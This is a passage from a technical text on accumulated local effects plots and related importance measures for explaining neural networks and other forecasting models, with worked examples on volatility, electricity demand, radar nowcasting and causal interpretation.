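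The limits for a change in the data have the same form. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of the other inputs, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The PD curve can move by at most $2Bd$, where $B$ is the largest absolute prediction. The ALE curve can move by at most $2L(x - x_{\min})d^*$, where $L$ is the model's steepest slope and $d^*$ is the largest distance found when the two distributions are compared separately at each value of the plotted input. The ALE limits don't cover decision trees, whose jumps have no finite slope.

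These limits are worst cases and can be very loose. Adding the ripple $0.01\sin(200x)$ to a model changes its slope by up to 2, so the limit allows the uncentred ALE curve to move by up to 2 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, but the curve actually moves by at most 0.01. The limits show which quantities matter, but they do not show that ALE is less stable than PD in practice.

In their experiments on changed data, Baniecki and colleagues used neural networks for credit, diabetes and simulated data. They compared PD plots with M plots, not with ALE plots, and PD plots were more stable on average. People can also distort effect plots deliberately, so a plot from someone with an interest in its shape is worth checking independently.

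Baniecki and colleagues did include ALE in their experiments on changed models, which used three-layer networks trained on six data sets. They added random noise to the weights one layer at a time, starting from the output, and measured how far each curve moved, using DALE for the ALE curves. They repeated this 20 times. In many cases the ALE curves changed much less than the PD and M curves, even when the noise had reduced the network's accuracy. Baniecki and colleagues count this as a failed test, since an explanation should change when the model does.

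The ALE curves may still have been correct despite this result. DALE computed each one from the slopes of the altered network, so a small change in a curve may mean that the average slopes near the data had changed little. But the result shows that a damaged network can keep a plausible ALE curve. A sensible-looking curve is therefore weak evidence that the forecasts are good, and an analyst needs to check the network's accuracy separately.

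## What ALE has shown about which inputs drive forecasts

A neural network with several hundred inputs has an ALE curve for each one, which is too many to read. Analysts therefore often reduce each curve to an importance measure and rank the inputs by it.

### From a curve to a score

The simplest measure is the standard deviation of the ALE curve over the data:

$$I_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat f_j(x_{i,j})^2}$$

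Here $\hat f_j$ is the centred curve for input $j$. In the earlier example with six observations of $x_1x_2$, the curve has heights of −3.67, −0.67 and 4.33, each for two observations, so the score for $x_1$ is √((13.4 + 0.4 + 18.8) / 3) = 3.30. The score has the same unit as the forecast.

An input scores high only if its curve is steep and its values vary. If the same model adds 50 rentals per degree in two cities, temperature scores 400 in the city where its standard deviation is 8 degrees and 100 in the city where its standard deviation is 2 degrees. In an additive model, the score is the standard deviation of the input's own term, no matter how strongly the inputs are correlated.

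The measure misses effects that occur only through interactions. In the earlier train example with equal numbers of working days and days off, sunshine scores zero because its opposite effects cancel. Zhu and Apley define a second score that adds all the input's pair effects to its curve before taking the variance. But this score requires 23 surfaces for each input of a network with 24 lags, and it still misses interactions among three or more inputs.

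### Accumulating before averaging

Their 2025 paper on importance offers a more general solution. The path-based measure accumulates individual local effects instead of bin averages, which gives a collection of curves, and then takes the variance of the whole collection:

1. Compute a local effect for each observation, as for an ordinary ALE curve.
2. Link one observation from each bin into a path that runs across the input's range, and repeat until every observation belongs to a path.
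3. Add up the local effects along each path.
4. Shift the resulting curves so that they all cross zero at the same value of the input, usually near its average.
5. Take the variance of the curves' heights over all paths and all observed values of the input. Its square root is the score.

In the train example, half of the paths rise by 500 passengers per hour of sunshine and half fall by 500. If sunshine has a standard deviation of 3 hours, its path score is 500 × 3 = 1,500 passengers. If there were five working days for every two days off, the ordinary score would be 643, but the path score would still be 1,500. Zhu and Apley prove that the path score is never below the ordinary score and that the two are equal only if the input enters the model additively, so a large gap points to an interaction.

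The result depends on how the analyst links the observations. The simplest rule sorts the local effects in each bin by size and links those of the same rank across bins. This works well for smooth models, but in a random forest many local effects are large or small only by chance. The rule links these extremes to each other, which inflates the score.

A second rule links observations whose other inputs are similar. It divides the observations in every bin at the median of one other input, the one for which the average local effects in the two halves differ most. It then splits each half the same way until each group has one observation per bin. In one test with a forest, an input absent from the true formula scored 0.213 under the first rule and 0.041 under the second. For neural networks, the two rules gave nearly the same scores.

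Correlation also affects how much the path score adds. For the product of two standard normal inputs with correlation $r$, the ordinary ALE curve has a variance of $r^2/2$, and the paths sorted by size have a variance of $1 - r^2/2$. The scores are the square roots of these variances, so they are 0 and 1 at $r = 0$ but 0.64 and 0.77 at $r = 0.9$, where the ALE curve includes much of the interaction. A small gap between the scores is therefore weaker evidence against an interaction when the inputs are correlated.

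### Permutation and Shapley measures

The most common alternative to ALE is permutation importance, in which an analyst shuffles one input's column and records how much the model's squared error rises. Shapley measures use a rule from game theory to split the difference between each prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. Each input's share is the average change in the prediction when that input is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time. An input's overall score can then be the average of its squared shares across predictions.

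Both methods need replacement values for some inputs. The marginal versions draw them from the whole data set, which creates unrealistic rows, as a PD plot does. The conditional versions draw them only from rows that match on the other inputs, which limits extrapolation but changes what the score measures.

Zhu and Apley work out the scores for a linear model. In the simplest case, the model is just $x_1$, and a second input that the model ignores has a correlation of 0.9 with it. Both inputs have a variance of 1. The scores are variances, with the permutation scores halved to put them on the same scale:

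| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ (ignored by the model) |
|---|---|---|
| ALE, ordinary or path-based | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal permutation | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal Shapley | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional permutation | 0.19 | 0 |
| Conditional Shapley | 0.39 | 0.20 |

Conditional permutation gives $x_1$ a low score because $x_1$ hardly varies once $x_2$ is known. Zhu and Apley consider this a fundamental flaw and leave the conditional measures out of their simulations. Their objection is too strong for some purposes, because conditional permutation, as they note, estimates how much accuracy a forecaster would lose by dropping the input and refitting the model. For a grid operator deciding whether to keep paying for one of two neighbouring weather stations, 0.19 is the more useful number. The conditional Shapley score of 0.20 for an input the model never uses is harder to defend as a description of the model.

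The marginal measures look perfect in the table because the formula holds everywhere. With a fitted network, they depend on how the network extrapolates.

### Small samples and large ones

To see how much this matters, Zhu and Apley returned to the 200 points scattered around the diagonal of a square, with an outcome of $x_1 + x_2^2$ plus noise. They trained 100 networks, each on a new sample, and scored both inputs. The table gives the mean scores and their standard deviations over the 100 networks, with the permutation scores divided by √2 for comparison:

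| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Most unequal pair from one network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 0.293 | 0.304 | |
| ALE curve | 0.288 ± 0.036 | 0.307 ± 0.031 | 0.202 and 0.379 |
| ALE, similar rows linked | 0.289 ± 0.034 | 0.308 ± 0.031 | 0.202 and 0.379 |
| Marginal permutation | 0.335 ± 0.092 | 0.363 ± 0.132 | 0.142 and 0.658 |
| Marginal Shapley | 0.301 ± 0.067 | 0.328 ± 0.132 | 0.689 and 0.005 |

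For one network, the Shapley measure gave almost no importance to an input that matters as much as the other. The ALE scores varied much less, but the average gap between the two inputs' scores was 0.051, when the correct gap is about 0.011, so an analyst with a single network could still easily rank the inputs wrongly.

A second simulation used 10,000 observations. Three inputs had main effects of equal size, $x_1$ and $x_2$ also interacted, and a fourth input had no effect. The correlation between $x_2$ and $x_3$ was 0.9. The path scores below come from the rule that links similar rows:

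| | Correct total | Network: path | Network: permutation | Network: Shapley | Forest: path | Forest: permutation | Forest: Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.31 | 1.69 | 1.62 | 1.28 |
| $x_2$ | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.64 | 1.34 | 1.65 | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| $x_3$ | 1.15 | 1.14 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.24 | 1.42 | 1.37 |
| $x_4$ | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

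All three measures rank the network's inputs in essentially the same order. The Shapley scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are lower because the method splits an interaction equally between the two inputs, which would give a score of 1.29 for the true formula. For the forest, the marginal measures wrongly rank $x_3$ above $x_2$, although the forest predicted about as accurately as the network on realistic data.

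Zhu and Apley found that the network extrapolated better than the forest here, but in Selbæk and Hammer's simulations, PD curves reproduced the predictions of trees better than those of networks, so the type of model is not a reliable guide. For neural networks, the evidence that ALE ranks inputs better comes from the small-sample experiment. With 10,000 observations, ALE's main advantage was speed. On a laptop, the path scores took 2 to 3 seconds per input, permutation with 50 shuffles 10 seconds to a minute, and Shapley values 12 to 40 minutes. At that rate, Shapley scores for 24 lags would take 5 to 16 hours.

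### Working days in the bicycle model

The path measure made a visible difference for a new network trained on the hourly bicycle rentals. It has 35 hidden nodes and predicts the logarithm of rentals from ten inputs. These are the scores of the five inputs with the highest path scores:

| Input | ALE curve | Path | Permutation (not rescaled) | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 1.233 | 1.983 | 1.870 | 1.269 |
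| Working day | 0.090 | 0.561 | 0.671 | 0.240 |
| Feeling temperature | 0.262 | 0.363 | 0.401 | 0.245 |
| Quarter | 0.261 | 0.287 | 0.419 | 0.281 |
| Holiday | 0.025 | 0.268 | 0.287 | 0.058 |

The working-day marker ranks fifth by its ALE curve but second by its path score. Because of this gap, Zhu and Apley looked for interactions and found that the marker's strongest one was with the hour of the day. Their plot of the two inputs together shows rush-hour peaks only on working days, the same pattern that Gkolemis and colleagues found by splitting the data.

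Permutation also ranks working day second, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. All four methods change the working-day marker alone, which creates working Sundays, so their scores rely on the network's predictions for impossible days. An analyst could avoid this by changing the three calendar inputs together, using only combinations that occur on real days.

### The volatility of 29 stocks

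In *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting*, Kim Christensen, Mathias Siggaard and Bezirgen Veliyev used ALE scores to rank the inputs of models that forecast a stock's daily realized variance, the sum of its squared five-minute returns over a day. Their data covered 4,257 trading days from 2001 to 2017 for 29 of the 30 companies in the Dow Jones Industrial Average.

Their benchmark, known as HAR, is a linear regression on realized variance over the previous day, week and month. A larger data set adds nine inputs, including implied volatility (the market's expectation, taken from option prices), the past week's return, a marker for earnings announcements and an index of business conditions. These are the average differences in squared error from HAR on the test days:

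| Forecast horizon | Linear regression, all 12 inputs | Two-layer network, average of 10 | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | −3.4% | −11.5% | −9.9% |
| One week | +3.7% | −15.4% | −20.4% |
| One month | +29.0% | −21.4% | −39.6% |

To explain the one-day forecasts, Christensen and colleagues divided each input's range into 100 bins with equal numbers of training days. They scored each input by the standard deviation of its ALE curve, scaled the scores to add up to one across inputs, and then averaged them over the stocks.

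The previous day's variance, the previous week's variance and implied volatility were the leading inputs in the linear regression, its regularised version, the forest and the network. But implied volatility ranked higher in the forest and the network than in the two linear models. In the forest, the business conditions index mattered more than the previous month's variance.

Christensen and colleagues arbitrarily chose Apple as an illustration. Its curves are only slightly nonlinear, rising with all three leading inputs and falling with the past week's return. The linear regression also has a significant negative coefficient for the past week's return, which supports the direction of that curve but does not test the ranking of the inputs.

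### Why the order of lagged inputs is fragile

Christensen and colleagues interpret the high rank of implied volatility as a sign that the machine learning models rely more on market expectations than on past variance. The scores describe the fitted models, but they also depend on how the analyst defines the inputs. Suppose past variance and implied volatility each have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the model's forecast is 0.4 times past variance plus 0.5 times implied volatility. Implied volatility then ranks first, with a score of 0.5 against 0.4 for past variance.

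Suppose the model instead receives only the part of implied volatility that past variance does not explain, which has a standard deviation of 0.6. Its forecasts stay the same if the coefficient on past variance rises to 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. The scores become 0.8 for past variance and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for the remainder, so their order reverses. Christensen and colleagues tried this replacement as a check and reported roughly unchanged results, but they do not say whether the ranking changed.

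The three variance inputs also overlap, because the previous day belongs to both the previous week and the previous month. If a regression has coefficients of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 on the daily, weekly and monthly averages, the weekly average has the largest coefficient. But the previous day's variance enters all three averages, so its total weight is

$$0.3 + \frac{0.4}{5} + \frac{0.2}{22} = 0.389$$

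Each of the other four days in the week has a weight of only 0.089, so a higher score for the weekly average would not mean that older days matter more than yesterday. To compare days, an analyst would have to change one day's variance and recompute every average that contains it.

Scoring each lag separately causes a related problem. The three earlier models that use two equal temperature readings make identical forecasts, but their ALE scores for the two readings are in the ratios 10 to 0, 0 to 10 and 30 to 20. A score for the whole block of lags is more stable. In this example, moving both readings by one degree changes the forecast by 10 in all three models.

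### Rare events and turbulent periods

ALE gave the earnings marker a low score, although Christensen and colleagues consider announcements very important for forecasts of the surrounding days. They call this a weakness of ALE. If a yes-or-no input raises the forecast by $a$ when it is "yes", and it is "yes" on a share $p$ of days, its ALE score is $a\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. With four announcements in 252 trading days, that is about $0.13a$. Permutation importance has the same weakness, since its score is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large for every $p$. Any measure that averages over all days will give rare events low scores, so an analyst interested in announcements would do better to compute the effect on those days alone.

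Turbulent periods are also rare, but they can dominate a score because inputs such as past variance move so much during them. Suppose an input has a standard deviation of 1 on the calmest 90 percent of days and 5 on the rest, with the same average in both groups. Even with a constant model slope, the turbulent days contribute 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 of a total variance of 3.4, or about three quarters. The ranking then mostly reflects a few crises, though a reader would probably assume it describes ordinary days.

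The curves have the least detail in this range. With 2,964 training days and 100 bins, each bin holds about 30 days, so the most volatile 1 percent of days share a single bin. For the average stock, annualised volatility had a median of 17 percent and a maximum of 177 percent. The last bin must therefore be wide, and ALE has to move the volatility of some days far from its recorded value.

An ALE curve also combines calm and turbulent periods in a single curve. Its slope at low past variance comes from quiet days, when implied volatility is usually low too, and its slope at high past variance comes mostly from crises. Plotting the two periods separately would show whether the network responds differently in each. It would also help readers judge the forecasts, because the two-layer network's advantage over HAR shrank to about 7 percent on the 10 percent of test days with the highest realized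 variance.

### Electricity inputs spread over a map

Campagne and colleagues applied ALE to inputs that vary by place and time. Their software changes one value in one of the 12 French regions, such as the wind speed at 3 pm in Brittany, and keeps everything else as observed. It then adds up the changes in the forecasts for all regions, because a graph network also uses that value in its forecasts for neighbouring regions.

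Correlation between inputs explains how single wind values in the additive network could score below 14 MW when the whole wind group scored 2.6 GW. Wind speeds in neighbouring half-hours and regions tend to move together. If the effects of a thousand inputs rose and fell together, 2.6 MW each would add up to 2.6 GW, whereas independent effects of 14 MW each would have a sum with a standard deviation of only √1,000 × 14, or about 440 MW.

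To draw a curve for wind as a whole, the analyst would raise the wind speed by the same amount at every half-hour in every region. This is closer to real weather than a half-hour gust in one region while the wind elsewhere stays the same. The analyst would still have to keep the shift small and use only days when the wind was already close to the level being examined.

The single-value scores are more informative about timing. Among past values of net load, those from the two hours before the forecast had the largest effects, up to 320 MW. The most influential temperatures were for the afternoon of the day being forecast. However, Campagne and colleagues gave the model observed weather for that day. In practice, forecasters have only weather predictions, and a model trained on those might rely less on afternoon temperatures.

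The additive network's group contributions provide a second view of the same model, but they do not test whether another network would rank the inputs the same way. In a different experiment, on networks that forecast ordinary demand, Campagne and colleagues replaced all of one region's inputs with their yearly averages and measured the change in each region's forecast. Replacing a region's own inputs changed its forecast by 662 MW on average, compared with 27 to 146 MW for a neighbour's. When they trained the network three times, the correlation between the resulting rankings of neighbours ranged from 0.03 to 0.89. They did not recompute the ALE scores on retrained networks, where the order of inputs with similar scores could easily change.

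### Radar images of tornadic storms

In *Explainable Deep Learning for Probabilistic Nowcasting of Radar Reflectivity in Tornadic Storms*, Erickson, McGovern and Hill (2026) had to adapt ALE to images. Their network predicts radar reflectivity, which is how strongly a storm returns the radar signal, for the 30 minutes after a tornado forms. Its inputs are 15 radar images from the preceding 30 minutes and ten maps of weather variables such as temperature and wind. Each image covers 128 by 128 kilometres, with one pixel per square kilometre.

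To compute a curve for one radar image, Erickson and colleagues take the pixels whose reflectivity falls in a given bin. They set these pixels first to the bin's upper edge and then to its lower edge, run the network on both versions, and subtract. They add up the differences over the bins and the whole predicted image. Pixels outside the bin stay unchanged, so the altered image remains close to the original if the bins are narrow.

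The curves for images taken 30, 6 and 2 minutes before the tornado had similar shapes. Low reflectivity lowered the predictions and high reflectivity raised them. The curves for the weather variables also rose steadily. For temperature near the surface and the north-south wind higher up, most of the rise came at extreme values.

Permutation importance gave a different result for the radar images. Shuffling the five latest images, from 2 to 10 minutes before the tornado, raised the network's loss about seven times as much as shuffling the next most important group. Shuffling the earliest images had little effect. Erickson and colleagues conclude that the network has not fully learned how the images relate over time.

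Both results can be right, because the two methods measure different things. The ALE curve adds up changes over the whole predicted image, so it shows whether higher reflectivity in an input raises the total. Permutation also counts errors in a storm's location. If the network uses early images mainly to estimate a storm's intensity and the latest ones to locate it, the ALE curves could look alike even though shuffling the latest images would increase the error far more. Extrapolation may also exaggerate the gap, since shuffling produces sequences in which one storm vanishes and another appears somewhere else two minutes later.

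This study's published formula adds the differences in each bin, whereas ordinary ALE averages them over the pixels there. If the software follows the formula, the curves will be steeper over reflectivity ranges that cover more of the image, even when each pixel has the same effect.

As a further check, Erickson and colleagues mapped the network's gradients for one storm. The predictions were most sensitive to the storm's core, in both the earliest and the latest image. This agrees with the radar curves, but a single storm is not enough to establish how much each time step contributes.

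### Changing one node or many

On a graph, the analyst must also decide how many nodes to change at once. With ordinary tables, software usually changes all the observations in a bin together, which is harmless because the model treats each row separately. In a two-layer graph network, a node's prediction depends on every node within two steps, so nodes changed together can affect each other's predictions.

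Kaczyńska, Sienkiewicz and Ślęzak (2026), in *Accumulated local effects and graph neural networks for link prediction*, measured the resulting error. Their networks predict whether two nodes are linked, which raises the same problem even though it is not a forecast over time. An exact method changes one node, runs the network and restores the node before changing the next. An approximate method changes a whole batch at once and needs far fewer runs.

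One of their data sets has 159,734 research papers on artificial intelligence, with 227,565 citations between them. The input of interest was the share of a paper's authors who work at large technology companies. Another is a map of blood vessels in a mouse brain, with about 1.7 million nodes, where they varied the vertical position. They also built an artificial graph in which the probability of a link is

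$$p = \frac{x_u + x_v + 2}{4}$$

where $x_u$ and $x_v$ are input values between −1 and 1 for the two nodes. The correct curve for either value is a straight line that rises by 0.5 over this range.

On the artificial graph, the approximate curve moved further from the correct line as the number of nodes per batch grew, while the exact method stayed accurate. Kaczyńska and colleagues found the exact method more stable overall, especially with small samples, but the two methods' explanations did not differ significantly. The approximation may therefore be good enough for a first look at a large, sparse graph, where few of the changed nodes lie within two steps of each other. The 12 French regions are a much harder case because almost all of them are neighbours in some of Campagne and colleagues' graphs.

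For a regional forecaster, the two methods can also suit different practical questions. Suppose each region's demand forecast rises by 5 MW per degree of its own temperature and by 2 MW per degree of its one neighbour's. Changing one region's temperature at a time gives an effect of 5 MW per degree on that region's forecast. Changing both together gives 7 MW per degree, which overstates the effect of either input alone but is correct for a heatwave covering both regions.

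## What an ALE curve can say about the world being forecast

If the ALE curve for temperature in a demand-forecasting network rises by 5 MW per degree on hot days, an analyst might conclude that a slightly higher temperature raises the network's forecast, that the network has an internal step for air conditioning, or that hotter weather makes people use more electricity. The first conclusion is about the network's response, which ALE measures. The second is about the network's computation, about which ALE provides almost no evidence. The third is about the world, and ALE supports it only with further assumptions.

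### Response, computation and outcome

Two networks can make identical predictions in different ways. One might multiply $x_1$ by $x_2$ directly, while another uses

$$x_1x_2 = \frac{(x_1+x_2)^2 - (x_1-x_2)^2}{4}$$

Networks that make the same prediction for every input also have the same ALE curves. A curve that isn't flat shows that the input enters the computation somewhere, but to learn more about that computation, a researcher has to examine the weights and the values inside the network.

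An analyst may not need to understand how a network computes its forecasts to learn about the world from them. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* separates auditing a model from using it to study a phenomenon, and argues that only the whole model, not its parts individually, represents properties of the phenomenon. On this view, the analyst can ask whether the network's predictions match the average outcome for each combination of inputs.

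An ALE curve cannot show whether the network matches the world it forecasts, because it is calculated from the network and the recorded inputs, without the outcomes. Replacing every recorded demand outcome with a random number, without retraining the network, would leave the curve unchanged. Evidence that the network is right has to come from its forecast errors, and when inputs are correlated, even perfect forecasts may not be enough.

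### Slopes that the data leave open

Suppose $x_2 = x_1$ in every observation, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outcome is $x_1 + x_2^2$. For any number $c$, the model

$$f_c(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2^2 + c\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

fits the data perfectly, because the last term is always zero. Its slope with respect to $x_1$ is $1 + c$ everywhere, so its ALE curves are

$$ALE_1(x_1) = (1 + c)\left(x_1 - \tfrac12\right), \qquad ALE_2(x_2) = x_2^2 - \tfrac13 - c\left(x_2 - \tfrac12\right)$$

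| $c$ | Change in the $x_1$ curve from 0 to 1 | Change in the $x_2$ curve from 0 to 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −2 | −1 | 3 | 2 |

The curve for $x_1$ rises, stays flat or falls depending on $c$, and no test of accuracy on such data can distinguish the models. ALE changes $x_1$ only by small amounts, but even a small change in $x_1$ alone leaves the line on which all the data lie. A readable model of the kind Rudin prefers would not help either, since $f_c$ is easy to read for every $c$. The data do determine the sum of the two curves, which shows what happens when both inputs rise together.

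Real inputs are rarely identical, so the data usually contain some information about $c$. In Apley and Zhu's simulation with 200 points near the diagonal, the two inputs typically differ by about 0.07, and the noise in the outcome has a standard deviation of 0.1. If an analyst knew the form of $f_c$ and had to estimate only $c$, the standard error would be about 0.1 / (0.07 × √200) = 0.1. If the inputs differed by only a tenth as much, the standard error would be 1, as large as the true slope of $x_1$, and about one sample in six would produce a curve that slopes the wrong way.

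Networks trained on the same data may still give the same $c$. Many training methods penalise large weights, which favours dividing an effect evenly between nearly identical inputs. If two equal temperature readings together raise the forecast by 10 per degree, the penalty favours 5 for each. Every retrained network might then produce the same two curves, but the even split would come from the penalty rather than the data.

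### Equally accurate models that disagree

The statistician Leo Breiman described this problem in 2001 and called it the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Biecek, Baniecki and colleagues (2023), in *Performance is not enough*, built an example with four models. They simulated 1,000 observations of

$$y = \sin\left(\frac{3x_1 + x_2}{5}\right) + \text{noise}$$

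and gave the models a third input, $x_3$, that does not appear in the formula. Each pair of inputs had a correlation of 0.9. A linear regression, a decision tree, a random forest and a neural network all reached an $R^2$ of 0.729 on test data, but their PD curves for $x_3$ disagreed. The tree ignored $x_3$, the regression gave it a small negative slope, the forest's curve rose, and the network's curve changed direction.

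Biecek and colleagues suggest ALE as a better way to examine correlated inputs, but it would not remove the disagreement between these models. The regression is additive and the tree uses only $x_1$, so their ALE curves have exactly the same shapes as their PD curves. Biecek and colleagues chose the data, settings and random seeds to produce this disagreement, so the example shows that it is possible, but not that it is common.

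Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025), in *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, looked for the same problem in 35 real data sets. They trained 2 to 22 models of various types on each, kept those with an error within 5 percent of the best model's, and averaged their PD curves. They drew a confidence band around the average by repeatedly resampling these models. On 15 of the 29 data sets with results, the band contained less than 70 percent of the best model's curve. For California house prices, where six of 13 models qualified, it contained 27 percent.

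These percentages are hard to interpret because the band describes uncertainty about the average curve, so it narrows as more models qualify. If the heights of 21 curves at a given point were normally distributed, a 95 percent band for their average would contain any one of them only about a third of the time. With two models, the band usually runs from one curve to the other and contains both. Cavus and colleagues found lower coverage on data sets where a larger share of models qualified and interpreted this as greater disagreement, but the narrowing of the band explains some of the pattern. The spread of the individual curves would be a better measure of disagreement.

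Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic recent test with neural networks in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. For every setting, they trained 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights, in the order of the training examples, in which nodes were randomly switched off during training, or in all of these. On one task, recognising spoken letters from 617 sound measurements, average accuracy was about 86 percent whichever source of randomness varied. They then took pairs of networks that had nearly the best accuracy and predicted the same class for the same observation, and compared the inputs that mattered most to each prediction.

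On the three tabular data sets, varying the starting weights generally produced less overlap in the networks' most important inputs than varying the other sources of randomness. The sources differed less on images. Apicella and colleagues scored inputs for single predictions and did not draw ALE curves, so their results show only that random starting weights can change which inputs a network responds to. They also caution that different scores are not conclusive evidence of different internal mechanisms.

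Disagreement between equally good models also lets analysts choose the explanation they prefer. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026), which compares automated modelling packages, calls this x-hacking. When near-optimal models produce similar curves, they could agree because they share a training method or because they all leave out the same cause. Their agreement can therefore be weaker evidence of a stable effect in the phenomenon itself than *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) takes it to be.

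### Direct and total effects

An ALE curve holds the other inputs fixed, so it shows what Zhu and Apley call "direct effects", a term from causal inference. A total effect also includes changes that pass through other inputs. Suppose a network receives both sunshine and temperature but uses only temperature, and its forecast falls by 200 MW per degree. The ALE curve for sunshine is flat because the network doesn't use sunshine, but if an extra hour of sunshine warms the air by one degree, its total effect is to lower the forecast by 200 MW.

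The difference matters to anyone who audits a model for discrimination. A lender's network might leave out an applicant's sex but use occupation and income, which can depend on sex. Loftus, Bynum and colleagues, in *Model-agnostic explanations and their limitations*, point out that PD plots and Shapley scores always show no effect for an input the model does not take. ALE plots also show no effect in that case, so a flat curve rules out direct use of the input on average but not indirect discrimination.

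Liu and colleagues show how ALE relates to effects that pass through correlated inputs. They assume that each other input is a function of the plotted one plus independent noise, and prove that

$$M_j(x_j) = ALE_j(x_j) + \sum_{k \ne j} C_{k,j}(x_j) + \text{constant}$$

Here $M_j$ is the M plot. Each cross effect $C_{k,j}$ multiplies the model's slope for input $k$ by the rate at which input $k$ changes with input $j$, and accumulates the result. In one simulation, they used

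$$x_2 = 0.8x_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad x_3 = -x_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad y = x_1^2 + x_2 + \text{noise}$$

The network's ALE curve for $x_3$ was flat, as it should be, because $x_3$ is not in the formula for $y$. But the cross effects were strong, and in this setup they add up to roughly $x_3^2 - 0.8x_3$, which the M plot shows.

Liu and colleagues call these cross effects "indirect effects", but here $x_3$ is a by-product of $x_1$, and changing it would alter neither $x_1$ nor the outcome $y$. If $x_3$ had instead caused $x_1$, the data, network and plots could have been nearly the same, but changing $x_3$ would have changed the outcome by about $x_3^2 - 0.8x_3$. We can tell the two cases apart only if we know which input influences which.

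Their home lending example shows that the division into own and cross effects can also be unstable. Three of the 24 inputs had similar overall scores. For two of them, the score came mainly from the input's own ALE curve, and this pattern stayed fairly stable when the researchers retrained the network. The third depended more on cross effects, whose sizes changed from run to run.

### Adding a causal model

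To show total effects, Loftus and colleagues require the analyst to state how the inputs influence one another. Their causal dependence plots use this explanatory causal model as follows:

1. Set the plotted input to a chosen value in one row of data.
2. Use the causal model to update every input that the plotted one influences, keeping the row's own random variation.
3. Run the network on the altered row.
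4. Repeat for other rows and values, and average the predictions at each value.

This gives a total dependence plot. If the analyst resets the downstream inputs to their recorded values before step 3, the result is a PD plot. In the earlier salary example, parents' income $P$, school funding $F$ and graduates' salaries $S$ follow

$$F = 2P^3 + \text{noise}, \qquad S = F - P^2 + \text{noise}$$

When income $P$ rises from 0 to 1.5, the average salary falls by $1.5^2 = 2.25$ if funding stays fixed, but rises by $2 \times 1.5^3 - 2.25 = 4.5$ if funding responds to income. The ALE curve of the true formula would have the shape of $-P^2$. But the ALE curve of the random forest that Loftus and colleagues trained rose slightly, which is the wrong direction for the direct effect and much too shallow for the total effect. The curve probably includes part of the effect of funding, because income and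 funding are strongly correlated.

One example with real data uses a neural network that predicts the level of one protein in human cells from the levels of others. As the level of the protein PKA rises, the ALE curve falls overall, but the total dependence plot rises. Both plots describe the same network, but the total dependence plot also relies on a causal diagram from earlier biological research.

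A total dependence plot can cover a variable that the network does not receive, as long as the causal model includes it. Auditors could use this to study indirect discrimination. However, a wrong causal model produces a misleading plot. The plot can also still rely on extrapolation, because the method updates the inputs that temperature influences but not the causes of temperature, so it would still create a January day at 26 °C.

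### From the forecast to the outcome

ALE measures an input's direct effect on the real outcome only if the network's slopes match those of the true average outcome near the data. The other inputs must also account for all common causes of the plotted input and the outcome, and any that the plotted input influences must not share unmeasured causes with the outcome. ALE requires less than the back-door reading of PD in two respects. The plotted input may influence other inputs, since ALE holds them fixed, and it needs to vary only a little while the others stay the same.

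The most familiar reason these conditions fail is an omitted cause. A network that forecasts storms from a barometer reading would have a steep ALE curve, but moving the needle by hand would not cause a storm. The reading predicts storms because it depends on air pressure. Implied volatility may work similarly in forecasts of stock volatility. Traders pay more for options when they expect the stock to be volatile, so the curve could rise even if option prices had no influence on the stock.

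*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with five inputs, of which $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ do not cause the outcome. A linear regression explained 94 percent of the variance and gave all five inputs coefficients of nearly the same size, between 0.32 and 0.35 in absolute value, with only that of $x_3$ negative. The model's ALE curves are straight lines with these slopes, so the inputs that do not cause the outcome look as influential as those that do. Good forecasts do not show that a model's inputs are causes, because a model can predict well from anything associated with the outcome.

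Zhu and Apley illustrate omitted causes with scurvy. A regression of scurvy on sailors' citrus consumption would suggest that citrus prevents the disease, but boiled citrus juice did not protect them. Vitamin C prevents scurvy, boiling degrades it, and the regression left it out. Zhu and Apley expect that a model with vitamin C as an input would give a more accurate understanding of the causes.

Adding vitamin C to the model would also change what the ALE curve for citrus means. If vitamin C accounts for the whole benefit, a good model that includes it has a flat curve for citrus, even though eating fresh citrus prevents scurvy. The regression without vitamin C was right about fresh fruit but failed for boiled juice, because boiling destroys much of the vitamin C that citrus normally supplies. A sailor choosing provisions needs to know the total effect of the available food, while a doctor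 developing a remedy needs to know which ingredient works.

### Poor models and changed conditions

Molnar and colleagues list causal overinterpretation as the last of their pitfalls. The others are using one method for every purpose, explaining a model that generalises badly, choosing a needlessly complex model, ignoring dependence or interactions between inputs, ignoring uncertainty, and failing to cope with large numbers of inputs. In many of these cases, a method may describe the model correctly and still mislead someone who wants to learn about the world.

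In one of their examples, they trained boosted trees to predict a random number from 20 unrelated inputs. The trees overfitted the small sample, so they relied on many inputs although none carried any information. Shapley scores correctly showed this reliance, while permutation importance on new data also correctly showed that no input helped the predictions. Like the Shapley scores, ALE curves would describe patterns in the trees that do not exist outside the training sample.

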